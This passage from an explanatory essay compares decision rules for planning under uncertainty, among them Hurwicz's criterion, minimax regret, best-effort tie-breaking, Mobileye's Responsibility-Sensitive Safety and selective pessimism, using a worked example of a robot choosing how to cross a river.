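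The score isn't a guaranteed minimum reward. The ford guarantees only 5, which is 0.7 less than the robot could have guaranteed. The weight limits this loss, because the agent gives up one unit of guaranteed reward only if the best case improves by at least t/(1 − t) units. At t = 0.8 that is four units, so giving up 0.7 requires a gain of at least 2.8, and the robot gains 3.8.

Hurwicz was more interested in showing why someone might look only at the best and worst outcomes. The blog essay *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* gives a simplified version of the argument. Suppose a river may be calm, choppy or flooded, and the agent has no probabilities for these states. One option pays 10 only if the river floods. Another pays 10 if it is calm or choppy. If merging "calm" and "choppy" into "not flooded" makes no difference, each option pays in one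 state out of two. If relabelling the states also makes no difference, the agent must be indifferent between the options, so a prize in two states out of three is worth no more than the same prize in one.

It is hard to accept that an option yielding 10 in calm or choppy water gets the same score as one yielding 10 only in calm water, since the first is never worse and sometimes better. The essay concludes that a rule based only on the extremes is too restrictive, because requiring the agent to prefer the better option here would contradict the other conditions. A reader replied that anyone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to weigh the cases in between.

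Kosoy examined the weighted rule for infra-Bayesian agents, which apply maximin within each hypothesis, and found that ordinary maximin can reproduce it. The construction mixes every model in the set with the model that is best for the chosen action, in the proportions t and 1 − t. With t = 0.8, the ford's highest risk falls from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.404, and its worst-case value becomes 5.96, which equals its Hurwicz score. A Hurwicz agent therefore acts like a maximin agent with a smaller uncertainty set. This doesn't make planning easier, because the planner must know the Hurwicz choice before it can build the smaller set.

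Kosoy also asked which decision rules allow an agent to learn, meaning that it eventually does nearly as well as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. In environments with finitely many states where the agent can always recover from its mistakes, the weighted rule allows this, but many other rules don't, including some that add up the worst cases for two different reward functions. Kosoy left open whether any other rules work, apart from those that treat Nature as an ally. Finding one would give agents that have to learn more rules to choose from, while showing that none exist would be a new argument for maximin and its weighted variants.

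### Minimising the largest regret

An action's regret is how much worse it does than the best action available in the same environment. A minimax-regret planner finds each action's largest regret across the possible environments and picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

Wading has its largest regret, 1, when the ford's risk is 0.5 and the bridge is perfectly safe, because the ford is then worth 5 and the bridge 6. Taking the bridge has its largest regret, 4.1, when the ford's risk is 0.02 and the bridge's is 0.05, because the ford is then worth 9.8 and the bridge 5.7. The largest regret for waiting is 8.8. The robot therefore wades, since that option has the smallest maximum regret.

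This lowers the floor by 0.7 but guarantees that the robot's choice is within 1 of the best choice in every environment in the set. The opponent no longer gains by choosing an environment that is equally bad for every option. For example, if a dam might burst and destroy the robot wherever it is, the burst causes no regret because all the options lose equally. The same possibility can leave a maximin planner with a three-way tie.

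Minimising regret also gives an agent a reason to explore. In the earlier slot-machine example, the first arm pays 1 half the time, the second arm is unknown, and the agent has 100 pulls. If the agent always pulls the first arm, its regret could be as high as 50, because the second arm might always pay. A maximin agent refuses to try the second arm, but ten trial pulls would reduce the largest regret to 5. But if the first pull of the second arm might break the machine and leave the agent with nothing, the trial could also cause a regret of 50, so an agent minimising regret no longer has a reason to prefer it.

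The main objection is that an option the agent doesn't choose can change its decision. Suppose someone offers the robot a raft that works well only in a strong current. The raft is worth nothing when the ford's risk is 0.02 and 9.5 when the risk is 0.5, and its value rises linearly in between.

| Action | Largest regret without the raft | Largest regret with the raft |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | **1** | 4.5 |
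| Bridge | 4.1 | **4.1** |
| Wait | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Raft | – | 9.8 |

The robot now takes the bridge, although neither the ford nor the bridge has changed. This violates Milnor's condition that adding an action shouldn't change the ranking of the others. One defence is that the raft shows how much better the robot could do in a strong current, but the robot's choice between two crossings shouldn't depend on whether its designer happened to list a raft it won't use.

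### Breaking ties without lowering the floor

Abate and colleagues still require the best worst-case result, and use other environments only to choose between policies that achieve it. Among these, a policy is best-effort if no other policy does at least as well in every environment in the set and better in at least one.

In their example, an agent starts in a state that pays nothing and tries to reach one that pays 1 per step. The first action succeeds with probability ξ and the second with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. From the paying state, the agent has an even chance of falling back at each step. If ξ is 0, neither action ever succeeds, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0 and maximin is indifferent between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values from the starting state are as follows:

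| ξ | Always the first action | Always the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

The second action is at least as good everywhere and better whenever ξ is above 0, so only the policy that always chooses it is best-effort.

To find such a policy, the planner first computes all the policies with the highest worst-case value. If there are several, it keeps those with the highest best-case value. If some are still tied, it compares how quickly their values change as the probabilities move between the worst case and the best case. Abate and colleagues prove that a best-effort policy with the highest worst-case value always exists if the uncertainty set is rectangular by state.

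They tested the method on grids where the agent had two actions for moving in each direction. One had a fixed chance of slipping, and the other had a range of possible chances, with that fixed chance as its maximum. The action with the range was never worse, but PRISM, a widely used planning program, mostly chose whichever action was listed first. When the action with the range was listed second, PRISM chose it in 21% to 23% of states. With the best-case check, the planner chose it in every state. The check less than doubled the running time, and on a grid with 10,000 states it added about a tenth.

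In the river example, the rule changes nothing, because the bridge alone has the highest floor. The rule does help if the probability that the dam bursts could be anything from 0 to 1. All three actions then have a floor of 0, but both crossings are better than waiting whenever the robot has some chance of surviving, so the rule excludes waiting. It allows either crossing, because each is better than the other in some environments, and the best-case check then selects the ford.

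A designer gives up nothing by adding this rule to a maximin planner, but exact ties are rare when ranges come from data. Abate and colleagues suggest extending the rule to near-ties as a next step. For example, a planner that accepted any plan with a floor within 0.7 of the highest could consider the ford as well as the bridge. The designer would then have to decide how far to lower the floor in exchange for better results in other cases.

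### Limiting the opponent by agreement

The planner can also keep the maximin rule but limit the opponent to behavior that people have agreed to expect. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems, took this approach to automated driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

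Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident. If other cars surround it on a motorway, it cannot stop them from crashing into it. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, which is how they interpret the legal duty to take reasonable care. They also wanted driving to remain agile, because an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

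The rule for following another car shows how the limits work. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance as

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

The car behind has speed v and the car in front has speed w. The formula assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at up to B. During its reaction time ρ, the car behind accelerates at up to a, and then it brakes at b or harder.

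Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and can brake at between 4 and 8 m/s². The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during its reaction time of 0.5 seconds, covering 10.25 metres, and then needs 55.1 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². The car in front needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², so the safe distance is about 40 metres. If the car in front could stop instantly, the safe distance would be about 65 metres. With cars 5 metres long, a lane could then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590.

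The shorter distance guarantees safety only while the assumptions hold. If the car in front hits a wall and stops dead, a car 40 metres behind that can brake at only 4 m/s² will hit it at about 14 metres per second. Under RSS, the car behind has followed the rule and isn't to blame, but its passengers may still be hurt.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used formal verification to prove that the model's distances prevent collisions under its assumptions, whether cars are travelling in the same direction or towards each other. The proof can't show that real drivers will behave as assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the assumed values to discussion with regulators. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published a standard with a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users could reasonably be expected to do. An amendment in May 2026 added more scenarios and road users (IEEE,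 2026).

On the river, an authority might decide that robots may assume a risk of at most 0.4 at the ford. The ford's floor would then be 6, and a maximin robot would wade. If the risk were actually 0.5, the ford would be worth only 5 and the stated floor would be false. Calibration could set the limit from measured errors instead, but agreement lets everyone see what the robot assumes and hold someone responsible when the assumption fails. Agreement works best when the people concerned can influence the danger, as drivers can by not braking suddenly. It suits the river less well, because agreeing on a limit doesn't change the river's risk.

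### Pessimism about selected questions

In *safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen suggests being pessimistic about only some questions and neutral about the rest. An agent with examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but use ordinary probabilities for whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. It would then give that theory little weight, whereas a fully pessimistic agent might refuse to take the ferry as long as the theory fitted its data.

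The robot could apply this to the river by assuming the worst about the current and using its best guess for the bridge. The ford would then be worth 5 and the bridge 5.94, so it would take the bridge. If it instead assumed the worst only about the bridge, the ford would be worth 9 and the bridge 5.7, so it would wade. Its decision therefore depends as much on which questions it assumes the worst about as on the ranges.

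This approach suits designers who know which harms they most want to prevent and can supply examples. It can make an agent cautious about lying without making it cautious about harmless errands. But it gives up the main advantage of Cohen and Hutter's agent, which avoids unprecedented events even when nobody has listed them. With this approach, an unlisted danger gets only its ordinary probability, unless a mentor or another safeguard catches it.

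The questions may also be hard to separate. Whether the robot lies when it says "the bridge is safe" depends partly on what it believes about the bridge. If the opponent can choose the answer about lying but not the facts about the bridge, the opponent may have to describe a world that makes no sense. If the opponent can choose those facts too, the robot also becomes pessimistic about the bridge and anything else it might talk about.

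### The rules on one river

In the table, higher values are better except for regret. Unless noted otherwise, the final column assumes that the river's true risks lie within the robot's ranges.

| Rule | Ford | Bridge | Choice | What the robot can rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 9 | 5.94 | Ford | Its estimate, if the best guesses are right |
| Maximin | 5 | 5.7 | Bridge | At least 5.7 on average |
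| CVaR at 20% | 5 | 5.7 | Bridge | At least 5.7 if no outcome is over five times as likely as predicted |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.65 | Bridge | 5.65 minus a deduction for the model's error |
| Hurwicz, t = 0.8 | 5.96 | 5.76 | Ford | At least 5 on average |
| Largest regret | 1 | 4.1 | Ford | Within 1 of the best listed action |
| Maximin with best-effort ties | 5 | 5.7 | Bridge | At least 5.7 on average |
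| Agreed limit of 0.4 at the ford | 6 | 5.7 | Ford | At least 6 if the limit holds |
| Pessimism about the current only | 5 | 5.94 | Bridge | 5.94 if the best guess for the bridge is right |
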